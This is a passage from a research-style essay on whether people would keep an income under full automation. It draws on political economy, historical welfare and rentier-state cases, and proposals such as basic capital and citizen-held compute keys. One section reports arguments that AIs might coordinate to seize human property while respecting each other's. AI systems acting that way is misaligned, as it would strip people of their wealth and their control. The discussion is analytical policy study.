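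Under full automation, R would provide nearly everything, because f(g) would be close to zero for human workers. Machines might need reliable electricity and perhaps courts, but they would not need a literate public. The winning coalition could also shrink. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators now depend on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that an obedient automated army and bureaucracy would end that dependence. In a democracy, election rules determine W. Machines do not change those rules, but they make it easier for a leader to ignore an election, because the leader no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials.

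Coalition theory gives little reason to expect universal payments. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith criticise Acemoglu and Robinson for leaving out the possibility that a ruler buys off only some of the poor. If a tenth of the population were enough to keep order, a ruler could pay that tenth well and give the rest nothing.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in an earlier book by Bueno de Mesquita and others omitted important variables, which biased the results. This makes it less certain that democracies treat their citizens better because of coalition size rather than some other feature. If independent courts or political habits matter more, a smaller role for soldiers and officials would harm citizens less.

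### Soldiers and educated workers

Mass armies gave ordinary men something to bargain with. Von Knebel notes that most European laws granting universal suffrage came around major wars, and that governments found it easier to raise large armies when they also offered political rights. Industrial employers also had a reason to support public schooling, because they needed educated workers. He adds that this motive was probably weak for any single factory owner, who would have waited decades for a small part of the benefit.

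Drones and software could replace both groups. They could also remove some of the advantages that helped democracies compete with dictatorships. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20%, and he notes that democracies have a strong record in war. If an educated and free population no longer made a country richer or stronger, dictatorships would no longer be at a disadvantage for lacking one. That alone would not make an existing democracy collapse, because a country can keep institutions that no longer give it an advantage as long as rivals don't force it to give them up.

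The computer scientist David Duvenaud thinks competition between states would work against people whose labor is no longer needed. He told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Once people produce nothing, he argues, their main way to gain is to demand a larger share of a fixed sum, which leaves less for others. Many would have time to protest all day, and governments would no longer need them to move about freely for work. A state that restricted their liberties might therefore outcompete one that did not.

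Wiblin pointed out a tension in this argument, since it implies that people would lose their power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed that this was his view. He also conceded that people need not compete over a fixed sum, because they could campaign together for a larger payment to everyone.

### How comfort could turn into poverty

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) combines these arguments into a broader account. People keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that starves its people eventually has no soldiers or taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence keeps the systems in line,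 because no one has ever seen a society without it.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through dividends or transfers, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little influence over how the economy develops. The comfort objection describes a society in this condition. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because no one maintains the supply chains that keep people alive.

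Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and shaping opinion, which makes it harder for voters to pass laws that protect human income. *Polarization by Design* (2025) gives some support to the claim about opinion, using a formal model of rival elites who can pay to change public views. As persuasion becomes cheaper for both sides, the elites tend to push the public towards an even split, although rivalry sometimes leads them to keep it united. A divided public would find it harder to defend a payment that everyone needs.

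Duvenaud expects a comfortable period that could last a long time, until the machine economy has doubled so often that land or energy runs short. An acre that supports one family might then support millions of digital minds, and the government or the public might come to regard the family's use of it as selfish. The family would lose the acre only if someone both wanted it and could take it. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small income forever. His own comparison with European monarchs supports that doubt, since they often kept their palaces after losing nearly all their power.

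In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. AI would remove the financial reason. Parents might still prefer human teachers, for example, but no one would gain by funding the schools. Governments that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income might also fall behind governments that did not. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

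Even without the taxes, rulers would still have a reason to look after people, which is to stay in power. A leader who has to win elections has a reason to pay voters whether they work or not. Oil states differ enormously in how they treat their people, and Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. They do not trust concessions won from a dictatorship by threatening revolt, because the regime can take them back and AI would help it detect and defeat the next revolt.

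In Carvalho's version, the bleakest, owners in self-sufficient households would need other people even less than feudal lords did. They could lose any sense of shared identity with others and see no reason to fund a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely worst case that deserves attention because the harm would be great. All these accounts also depend on the assumption that AI will keep improving until it replaces nearly everyone, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises.

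### Why the owners might go on paying

Developed countries already support many people whose work has little market value, through large transfers to disabled, destitute and especially elderly people. Trammell and Ho (2026) cite these transfers in *Controlling the capital after AGI* and conclude that nothing rules out supporting unproductive people indefinitely.

The example is encouraging, but today's recipients have allies. Old people vote, and most workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. A working majority also pays for a dependent minority. Under full automation, a small group of owners would pay for nearly everyone else, and most owners would not expect to need the payments. Support for people with severe lifelong disabilities is a closer comparison, because most taxpayers will never need it, though many have a relative who does.

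Generosity would also cost owners a smaller share of their income as the economy grew. If they gave away 1% of a $10,000 trillion income out of kindness, each person would receive $12,000, the same as under the weak threat of revolt. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise pessimistic, agrees that a very small tax or private charity could keep everyone in great comfort. But he notes that once people have no leverage, even a government transfer is a form of charity, and he thinks the public is becoming less willing to support a generous welfare state.

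The cost of supporting everyone also depends on what recipients need. If land and energy prices rise in proportion to output, as in the earlier cost example, an adequate income for everyone always takes at least 10% of output. Owners who would gladly give away 1% might refuse to give 10%, especially if it meant leaving good land to people who use it less profitably.

Owners would not generally profit from paying people to buy their products, although it is often argued that they would because companies need customers. An owner who pays $100 in tax and gets it back when people buy $100 worth of goods has given the goods away. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) built a model in which some owners still gain. People buy necessities first and luxuries only when they can afford them. Each owner has a monopoly on a cheap way of making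 one product, and all owners pay the same tax rate. A luxury maker may therefore favour a basic income, because all the owners fund it and it lets ordinary people afford the luxury.

Makers of necessities have no such reason, since people buy their products anyway. If one luxury maker controls policy, it sets a basic income just high enough for people to afford its product, or as close to that as the state can fund through taxes. If owners compete through lobbying, the makers of necessities outbid the others, and there is no redistribution.

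Even the favourable case depends on people still earning something. In Saint-Paul's model, the basic income z is

z = τ(c_O − c_N)l / (c_O(1 − τ) + c_N τ)

where τ is the tax rate on profits, c_O and c_N are the labour costs of making a good by the old and new methods, and l is each person's earnings from unskilled work. If the old method costs 10, the new one costs 1 and the tax rate is 50%, people who earn 10 receive a basic income of about 8.2. People who earn 1 receive about 0.8, and people who earn nothing receive nothing. The model ignores the owners' own consumption, so all taxable profit comes from what workers spend, and without wages there is no spending to start the cycle. Real owners could tax what they sell one another and give people the proceeds, but a wish for customers would not explain why they did so.

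### Could the wealthy hold one another to it?

Trammell and Ho suggest that rich people might enforce payments among themselves. Taxpayers today in effect punish anyone who evades tax, because their taxes pay for the courts and inspectors. Each complies partly because the others would punish them for evading. In principle, owners could sustain transfers without a state in the same way, by refusing to deal with anyone who stopped paying. Trammell and Ho call this a "philanthropic equilibrium".

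A simple game shows why owners might keep paying. Two owners each gain 10 a year by trading with each other. Every year they decide whether to trade, and then each decides whether to pay 1 to the rest of the population. Suppose both trade and pay until either misses a payment, after which they never trade again. An owner who pays keeps 9 every year, while one who doesn't keeps 10 that year and gets nothing afterwards. Paying is better for anyone who values next year's income at more than a tenth of this year's, which nearly everyone does. The threat to stop trading is credible because an owner gains nothing by offering to trade with someone who refuses.

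The same game also has an equilibrium without transfers, in which both owners trade every year, neither pays, and neither punishes the other for not paying. An owner who paid alone would lose 1 and gain nothing. The game therefore shows that lasting transfers are possible, but not that they are likely. Both owners would prefer the equilibrium without transfers, since each would have 10 a year instead of 9.

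The owners could also agree to stop the payments. After a missed payment, both sides would be better off forgiving it than losing 10 a year forever, and an owner who expects forgiveness has little reason to pay. The threat is more believable with many owners, because those who pay can refuse to trade with one who doesn't and keep trading among themselves. But all the owners could still agree to stop paying, and the recipients could not prevent this because they have no move in the game. Trammell and Ho say that such renegotiation, as well as sudden shocks, would make the arrangement fragile. They know of no one who proposes relying on it.

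Carvalho's self-sufficient households would further weaken the threat to stop trading. Suppose each owner's yearly gain from trade is G times the payment. Paying is then worthwhile only for owners who value next year's income at least 1/G as much as this year's, or a tenth as much when G is 10. If robots can make almost everything at home and G falls below 1, the payment costs more than the trade is worth, and threatening to stop trading would not persuade owners to pay.

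Acemoglu and Robinson considered a related possibility in their revolt model by letting each side base its choices on the other's past actions. The elite's promises of future transfers are then more credible, so it can avoid extending the vote even when the threat of revolt is somewhat rarer. But if the threat is rare enough, those promises still fail. Devices that let ordinary people stop the machines would give them back a way to respond to the elite, and some of the schemes for sharing the gains include one.

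### Would human property survive?

People who own shares or land do not need anyone to decide each year to pay them, as people on transfers do, but they still rely on others to respect their claims. Growiec and colleagues noted that AIs that could own capital might come to hold nearly all of it without breaking any law. Mowshowitz adds that the economy would work badly if AIs could not own property. If people did not lose their wealth fast enough in the market, he expects AIs to coordinate to take it while still respecting one another's property. He notes that this has often happened to groups with much wealth but little power. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares holding a legal claim on a superintelligence to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

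Guive Assadi defends the opposite view in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He argues that AIs should have property rights, and that AIs with property would not steal from people because theft would undermine a system they value. An AI that helped expropriate humans might also fear that newer, more capable AIs could one day do the same to it.

The strength of this deterrent depends partly on how much people own. Suppose taking all human property would make the property system less reliable and reduce total wealth by 2%. If people owned half of everything, seizing it would raise the AIs' holdings from 50% to 98% of the original total. If people owned 1%, seizing it would lower the AIs' holdings from 99% to 98%, so they would do better to leave people alone. On these assumptions, the danger is greatest while people still own a great deal but can no longer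 defend it. A small share could be fairly safe, although it would give its owners little influence.

The 2% is the disputed figure. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a different rule about whose property counts. They might recognise only the property of AIs, or only that of beings able to coordinate at a superhuman level. A single superintelligence that outmatched everyone else would not need an economy of other owners, and no one would be left to learn from what it did. The interview also discusses Tasmania, where British settlers in the nineteenth century drove Aboriginal people off their land with great violence. Property among the settlers remained secure because they distinguished their own claims from those of the people they dispossessed.

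## Historical and national cases of people supported without being needed

Oil brings governments a large income that takes few people to produce. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on such income rather than on taxing its people's work. Rentier states offer some evidence of what rulers do with money their people did not earn for them. Some support their citizens lavishly, while others leave them in poverty.

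### Oil money and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10. He measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by national output, and allowed for income, religion and each country's earlier score. When oil wealth was one standard deviation higher, the democracy score five years later was 0.49 points lower. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the score was about 1.5 points lower.

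Exports of food and other farm goods, which employ far more people, had no such effect. The loss was smaller in rich countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year lowers the score by 0.93 in a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, but by 0.16 if the average income is $8,000. Ross suggested low taxes and spending on police as causes. He also suggested that growth from oil fails to draw people into the skilled, specialised jobs that helped them organise elsewhere. Growth from full automation would also fail to draw people into such jobs.

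Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. A stricter test compares each country only with its own past. Ross reported such a test in a footnote, and the effect of oil was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Haber and Menaldo built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) around that test, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for oil and mineral income to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on such income, only 8 showed the expected pattern, and 19 showed the opposite.

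Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic in those years, so comparing them with their own past shows no harm, but other countries changed much more.

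The size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect begins in 1980, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it begins in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Even then, oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy within the affected countries.

Politics may also affect oil production, because companies prefer to drill where courts protect their investments. To get around this, Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, compared countries using the oil production predicted from their sedimentary basins. Oil forms in these basins, where the earth's crust sank and filled with sediment over millions of years, and governments can't choose where they lie. One standard deviation more oil lowered democracy in 2008 by half a standard deviation and roughly halved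 tax revenue as a share of output. However, these basins are especially common in countries with large Muslim populations. When Cassidy adjusted for this, the effect on democracy shrank and could have been due to chance, while the effect on taxes remained large.

The harm in Cassidy's data was concentrated in countries that had few checks on their rulers in the 1950s and early 1960s. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, reached a similar result by another method, comparing 12 countries with weighted mixtures of similar countries that had no oil shock. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Ross (2015), reviewing the hundreds of studies that followed his own, concluded that petroleum tends to make authoritarian regimes more durable.

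There is therefore fairly good evidence that oil money keeps dictators in power, but only weak evidence that it destroys established democracies. Oil money can still distort elections. Brazil allocates offshore oil royalties to municipalities almost at random, and *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. Timor-Leste, however, became a stable democracy despite being poor and among the most oil-dependent countries in the world.

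These results would apply most directly to AI if governments owned the machines or taxed them heavily. If companies kept most of the profits, the better comparison might be oil before the 1970s, when its effect on democracy was hard to detect.

### Why Norway and the Gulf monarchies differ

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, when companies found oil there in the 1960s. The Intelligence Curse puts Norway's state-owned investment fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway pays citizens no dividend from the fund. Governments aim to put about 3% of its value a year, roughly $9,000 per person, into the ordinary budget, where most of it pays for public services and pensions.

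Norway shows that a democracy can save an oil windfall for decades, but its people have always had leverage over the government. Oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, most adults work and pay substantial taxes, and the government needs their votes.

The Gulf monarchies had no such democratic history, yet most now give their citizens free schooling and health care, cheap energy and a good chance of a government job. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) ask why some autocrats do this and others do not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in 1970, and both had oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. By 2010, child mortality had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman but was still 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money.

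Sultan Said, who ruled Oman when it began exporting oil, did not share the money either. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools were dangerous, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because "you educated the people". By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had grown into a Marxist movement that wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and a second group was organising in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

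Qaboos began building schools and clinics within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. He also kept increasing military spending, because oil income was growing fast enough to pay for both. Some rebels changed sides, and the army defeated the rest by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog tested the explanation on a worldwide sample. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in comparable oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, presumably because public services do not satisfy people who want their own state. Threats to the central government also had no consistent effect in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to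 spare. The evidence on primary schooling was mixed. British advisers also had more influence in Oman than foreigners have in most countries.

Oman's rulers did not withdraw the concessions they had made under threat, despite the warning in The Intelligence Curse about such concessions. Child mortality kept falling for more than thirty years after the rebels lost. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes last because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. That explanation depends on opponents still being dangerous, as they were in the Gulf. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits, and Kuwait gave every citizen about $3,500 and free basic food for more than a year.

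Cordella and Onder (2020) found in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict more effectively than grants to local governments.

Gulf governments have recently trimmed subsidies and introduced consumption taxes. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, and found a clear ranking. A government with such a ranking could cut the least popular benefits first and provoke less opposition.

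These benefits go to citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the work outside government. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, though several states have loosened the rules. Few migrants can become citizens. Migrants who strike risk deportation, and employers can recruit replacements from much poorer countries.

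The Gulf economies would stop without migrants, yet migrants receive far less than citizens whose work matters much less. Being needed as a group gives people little leverage if they cannot safely withhold their work together. The citizens' position is more encouraging for people without jobs, because citizens' income depends mainly on their legal status. But Gulf governments have restricted that status so tightly that most residents of the richest states don't have it.

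### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital. An ordinary law set the dividend at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years, and politicians followed that formula for more than three decades.

Then oil prices fell and left the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like other spending, and that the governor can veto it. The legislature set that year's payment at $1,100 in its budget, as Hughes (2017) reported in *PFD amount announced*.

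The payment has gone up and down since. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 and the legislature approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) describes as the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation. The first dividend was also $1,000, but in 1982 that bought about three times as much. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives $1,200 for 2026, of which $200 is energy relief. The remaining $1,000 matches the 2025 dividend but buys less because prices have risen.

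The fund itself is financially sound. It held $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Each year the state can draw 5% of the fund's average value over five years, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026) reports that this draw now supplies more than 60% of the general revenue that legislators are free to allocate. Dividends of $1,000 for just over 600,000 people took roughly a sixth of the draw. The rest helped pay for schools and other services in a state with no income tax.

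The dividend was cut even though almost every adult recipient can vote. Voters also want public services and low taxes, and the dividend competes with both. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of the income of someone who earns $20,000 a year and 0.5% of the income of someone who earns $200,000. An income tax would take more from the higher earner, who may well prefer the cut. A state could therefore keep a common fund intact for generations while paying its poorer owners less and less of it in cash.

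### Iran's cash transfers

Inflation can shrink a transfer without a vote. In December 2010 Iran sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which the state had kept very low, and began paying each person 455,000 rials a month to compensate. This was about $45 at the official exchange rate and more than a quarter of the median household's income. Over 70 million people received it, nearly the whole population, making it one of the closest things to a national basic income that any country has had.

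Iran's government never linked the payment to prices. Inflation averaged slightly under 25% a year over the following decade, and by 2020 the original payment bought about an eighth of what it had at the start. The higher energy prices also brought in less than the transfers cost, so raising the payment in line with inflation would have required money from elsewhere.

Protests and riots broke out across Iran in November 2019, when the government raised petrol prices and promised to return the money as new cash payments. Security forces killed hundreds of people. The first transfer had lost value slowly without provoking comparable unrest. When the government withdrew subsidies on imported food in 2022, it introduced payments of 3 to 4 million rials a month for most people. It evidently still saw cash as a way to limit unrest, but preferred to offer new payments when it needed them rather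 than guarantee the value of an old one.

### Nauru's phosphate money

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, became independent in 1968 and soon took over the phosphate mines that foreign companies and governments had run. For a time its income per person was among the highest in the world. Foreign workers did much of the mining. Nauruans paid no income tax and received free health care and schooling, and many had government jobs that involved little work.

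Because the phosphate would run out, the government put part of the income into a trust. At its peak, around 1990, the trust held more than 1 billion Australian dollars, about $100,000 for each inhabitant. If it had stayed at that level and earned 4% a year after inflation, it could have paid each person about $4,000 a year indefinitely. Instead, managers bought hotels and office towers that lost money, the government borrowed against them to cover its deficits, and some of the money disappeared. The trust also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. By 2004 creditors were seizing the remaining property.

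Nauruans had free elections throughout, and their parliament often removed governments. But no government saved enough, and voters had little reliable information about the accounts. No outside enemy or hostile elite was necessary for the scheme to fail.

Nauru afterwards lived largely on fishing licences, foreign aid and payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers. It could get this income because it was a sovereign state, an option individuals would not have if their basic income failed. In 2015 the government and foreign donors set up a new trust. The government gave up some control over the money to protect it. Donors sit on the committee that oversees the trust, and the government cannot make withdrawals for about twenty years.

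### Rome's grain dole

The longest-lasting of these schemes, in Rome, protected recipients against inflation because it gave them food rather than money. In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus had a law passed that let citizens in the capital buy cheap grain each month, and in 58 BC the grain became free. Each recipient got about 33 kilograms of wheat a month, enough to feed one adult well but not a family, so most still had to earn money, especially for rent.

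The provinces supplied the grain, mainly through taxes and rents collected in kind in Egypt, North Africa and Sicily. By 46 BC about 320,000 men received the dole. Julius Caesar cut the number to 150,000, and under Augustus it settled at around 200,000. Only male citizens who lived in Rome were eligible, whether or not they were poor, so the peasants in Egypt who grew the wheat got none.

Gracchus and his successors had wanted votes, which the emperors did not need. In AD 14 Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies to the Senate, but the dole continued for another four centuries. A hungry crowd in Rome was still dangerous to an emperor who lived nearby. During a shortage in AD 51, people in the Forum pelted the emperor Claudius with crusts of bread, and he escaped through a back door of the palace. Afterwards he offered to cover the losses of merchants who shipped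 grain in winter.

Later emperors added olive oil and pork and replaced the grain with bread. The coinage lost most of its silver during the third century, but the dole kept its value because it was food. The Vandals finally undermined it in 439, when they captured Carthage and with it the North African land that supplied the grain. Rome's population, already shrinking, fell much further.

Rome is a strong counterexample to the idea that payments must end soon after recipients lose the vote. It also fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that a ruler may pay only those who can threaten him. Perhaps one in 300 of the empire's inhabitants was on the list, and most of the others lived too far away to threaten the emperor.

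### English poor relief

A law of 1601 made every English parish support its own poor from a tax on local property. In many parishes, especially in the south, relief also came to supplement low wages. In 1795, magistrates in Berkshire agreed a scale of relief that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. The link to bread prices protected recipients from inflation better than many modern benefits do. By 1803 about a million people, a ninth of the population, received some relief. The yearly cost reached nearly £8 million in 1818, between 2% and 3% of national income.

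Farmers had their own reasons to support the relief system. They needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Winter payments kept labourers from moving away, and neighbours who employed no one shared the cost. In grain-growing parishes, farmers also dominated the meetings that set relief. Then threshing machines began to take over one of the main winter jobs. In 1830 labourers across southern England smashed hundreds of the machines and demanded higher wages and better relief. Courts sentenced about 500 of them to transportation to Australia, and 19 were hanged.

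The unrest helped persuade Parliament to reform elections in 1832, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts. But the reform gave the vote to middle-class men, many of whom paid the tax that funded poor relief, and not to farm labourers. It also denied the vote to anyone who had received relief in the past year. In 1834 the new Parliament passed a law designed to make relief less attractive than the worst-paid job, if necessary by offering it only inside a workhouse. Spending on relief fell from about £6.3 million that year to about £4 million in 1837.

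The law's supporters argued that generous relief discouraged work, and some said it encouraged the poor to have children. The first argument would lose its force under full automation, because no one would need the idle to work. Taxpayers would still want to pay less, and they would meet less resistance if recipients again had no vote.

Relief continued after 1834. Protests slowed the introduction of the new system in the industrial north, and most recipients went on living at home. Until 1918, men who received relief lost the right to vote. Parliament introduced old-age pensions without this penalty in 1908 and abolished what remained of the poor law in 1948.

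### Pensions and the votes of the old

Modern pensions are the largest example of regular payments to people who no longer work. Public pensions cost rich countries about 8% of national output on average, and Italy about twice that. In the United States, Social Security retirement and disability benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975.

Pensioners are unusually well placed to defend their pensions. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners can also say that they paid for their pensions while they worked, which people who have never had a job could not say.

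Even so, pensions can fall behind earnings. From 1980 British governments raised the basic state pension broadly in line with prices rather than earnings. Pensioners could buy as much as before, but over about thirty years the pension fell from roughly a quarter of average earnings to a sixth. Payments would fall behind in the same way, but further, if they only kept up with prices while a machine economy grew. Since 2011 the pension has usually risen by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, and politicians of all the main parties have been reluctant to break that promise.

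Pensioners' votes matter less when the government runs short of money. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because its foreign creditors demanded it and the state could not borrow elsewhere. The US Social Security trust fund is due to run out in the early 2030s, when benefits would automatically fall by roughly a quarter unless Congress acts. Both countries' difficulties come partly from having too few workers per pensioner, a problem that full automation would remove.

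### The cases compared

| Case | Source of income | Recipients' remaining leverage | Protection against inflation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil fund and ordinary taxes | Work, taxes, votes | Fund invested worldwide; services funded each year | Fund and services intact |
| Gulf citizens | Oil and gas | Threat of unrest; some military and state jobs | Strong for free services, weaker for cash | Generous for decades, with recent cuts |
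| Alaska | Invested oil revenue | Work and votes | None guaranteed for the dividend | Fund intact; payment far below its old formula |
| Iran | Higher energy prices and other state money | Work and riots; limited votes | None | First payment lost most of its value within ten years |
| Nauru | Phosphate and a trust | Votes | Investments that should have kept pace | Trust collapsed |
| Rome | Grain from the provinces | Riots; votes at first | Payment in food | Lasted over 500 years |
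| England to 1834 | Local property tax | Harvest work and riots | Bread scales in some parishes | Parliament restricted it |
| England after 1834 | Local property tax | Work and protest; votes only for those off relief | Food in workhouses; local decisions elsewhere | Smaller payments until other benefits replaced them |
| Modern pensions | Taxes on current workers, some savings | Votes and working relatives | Usually automatic | Large and durable, with cuts in fiscal crises |

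The schemes that lasted longest had both a reliable source of income and recipients whom rulers had some reason to fear or please. Neither was enough alone. Nauruans could dismiss their government, but their country ran out of money, while Equatorial Guinea had plenty of oil but a president who faced no mass movement.

In every case, though, the recipients or their relatives could still work, fight, vote or riot, and machines could not replace them in every role. Alaskans and Norwegians mostly have jobs. English labourers brought in the harvest, and pensioners have children who pay taxes. The Roman crowd had little economic value to the emperor, but he depended on human guards to control it.

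Bahrain has probably come closer than any other modern state to governing without its own people's cooperation. Its rulers recruit many of their police from abroad, and in March 2011 Saudi and Emirati forces entered the country as the government crushed mass protests. Citizens kept most of their benefits afterward, which is some evidence that rulers do not withdraw support as soon as they defeat their opponents. But the foreign police still wanted wages and could have refused to shoot, and the rulers had to consider that another uprising might succeed.

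## Schemes for sharing the gains and what each relies on

Proposals for sharing the gains from automation differ mainly in how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. Trammell and Ho order them by control, from charity, where recipients have none, to ownership of machines that each owner can switch off. Recipients with more control depend less on other people's goodwill, but the schemes that give them more control are harder to set up and can be dangerous.

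### From charity to shares

Charity lasts as long as rich people keep giving. A universal basic income lasts as long as voters control a government that can tax the machines' owners, and a government can tax only companies that do business in its territory. Shareholders receive dividends wherever a company moves, so a sovereign wealth fund that owns shares gives a country some protection against companies that leave. It also lets the state vote on company policy. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves, so they don't have to trust the state to collect the dividends and vote on their behalf.

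The ordering is not strict. Millions of small shareholders who seldom vote may influence a company less than one public fund that always votes, and companies can issue shares that carry no votes. Shareholders also depend on the law of the country where their assets are. A country without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, but the foreign government could then tax or freeze those shares. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

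Universal basic capital is also expensive to start. At a 5% return, a person needs $300,000 of capital to earn $15,000 a year. Giving that much to 8.2 billion people would take $2,460 trillion, about twenty times current annual world output, so governments would have to build up the holdings over time. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal under which large companies would transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which would issue everyone equal "supershares". If each company gave the fund new shares equal to 1% of its existing shares every year, the fund would own about 26% of each company after thirty years. Companies might move abroad to avoid this, so the proposal could tie each company's contribution to its sales in the country.

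### Capital or cash

People who receive cash can buy shares, buy a farm, or spend it all and rely on the next payment. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might assign capital instead. First, people may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to a world in which they can work and the state looks after them. Second, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, especially if the richest can turn self-replicating drones into political power, so each person's holding also helps protect other people. Third, one large public fund may be able to invest more cheaply and widely than millions of individuals.

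Holdings protect people from their own bad decisions, or from concentrated ownership, only if people keep them. Growiec and colleagues say that no one should be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise their effect on inequality would collapse. In 1992 Russia offered its citizens privatisation vouchers that they were allowed to sell. Many soon sold them for very little, and company managers and a few investors ended up with much of the country's industry.

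A ban on sales restricts people who have good reasons to sell. Someone who is dying and has no children could not spend the capital, and a family that would feel safer with its own farm could not sell its shares to buy one. The ban would also have to cover borrowing, since anyone who pledges thirty years of dividends for a loan has in effect sold them. People could borrow against future cash payments in the same way, and Trammell and Ho mention that a government could forbid borrowing against a basic income, as US law does for Social Security.

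### Machines that people can switch off

Larger shareholders can outvote small ones, and a government can rewrite company law. In the scheme at the far end of Trammell and Ho's ordering, each citizen therefore owns physical equipment, fitted with a device that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Owners could then stop production much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho offer this scheme to illustrate control taken to its limit, and they warn that it could be immensely risky for critical infrastructure. A hacker or foreign army that gained control of enough of these devices could cut off a country's electricity.

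*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a milder version. It argues that sharing wealth alone may not last, because governments can later withhold it. States could instead give each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen could activate or lease. Companies would have to pay citizens to use it, and citizens could refuse.

The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves important details open. If citizens together withheld the keys to 10% of all computing power, and the remaining capacity doubled every year, companies would make up the loss in about eight weeks. To keep their leverage, citizens would also need keys to a fixed share of all new chips, and someone would have to stop companies from making chips without locks. Citizens would lose their rent while they withheld their keys, so those without savings might give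 in first. Anyone who had already leased out a key for twenty years would have nothing to withhold.

### Constitutions, indexing and permits

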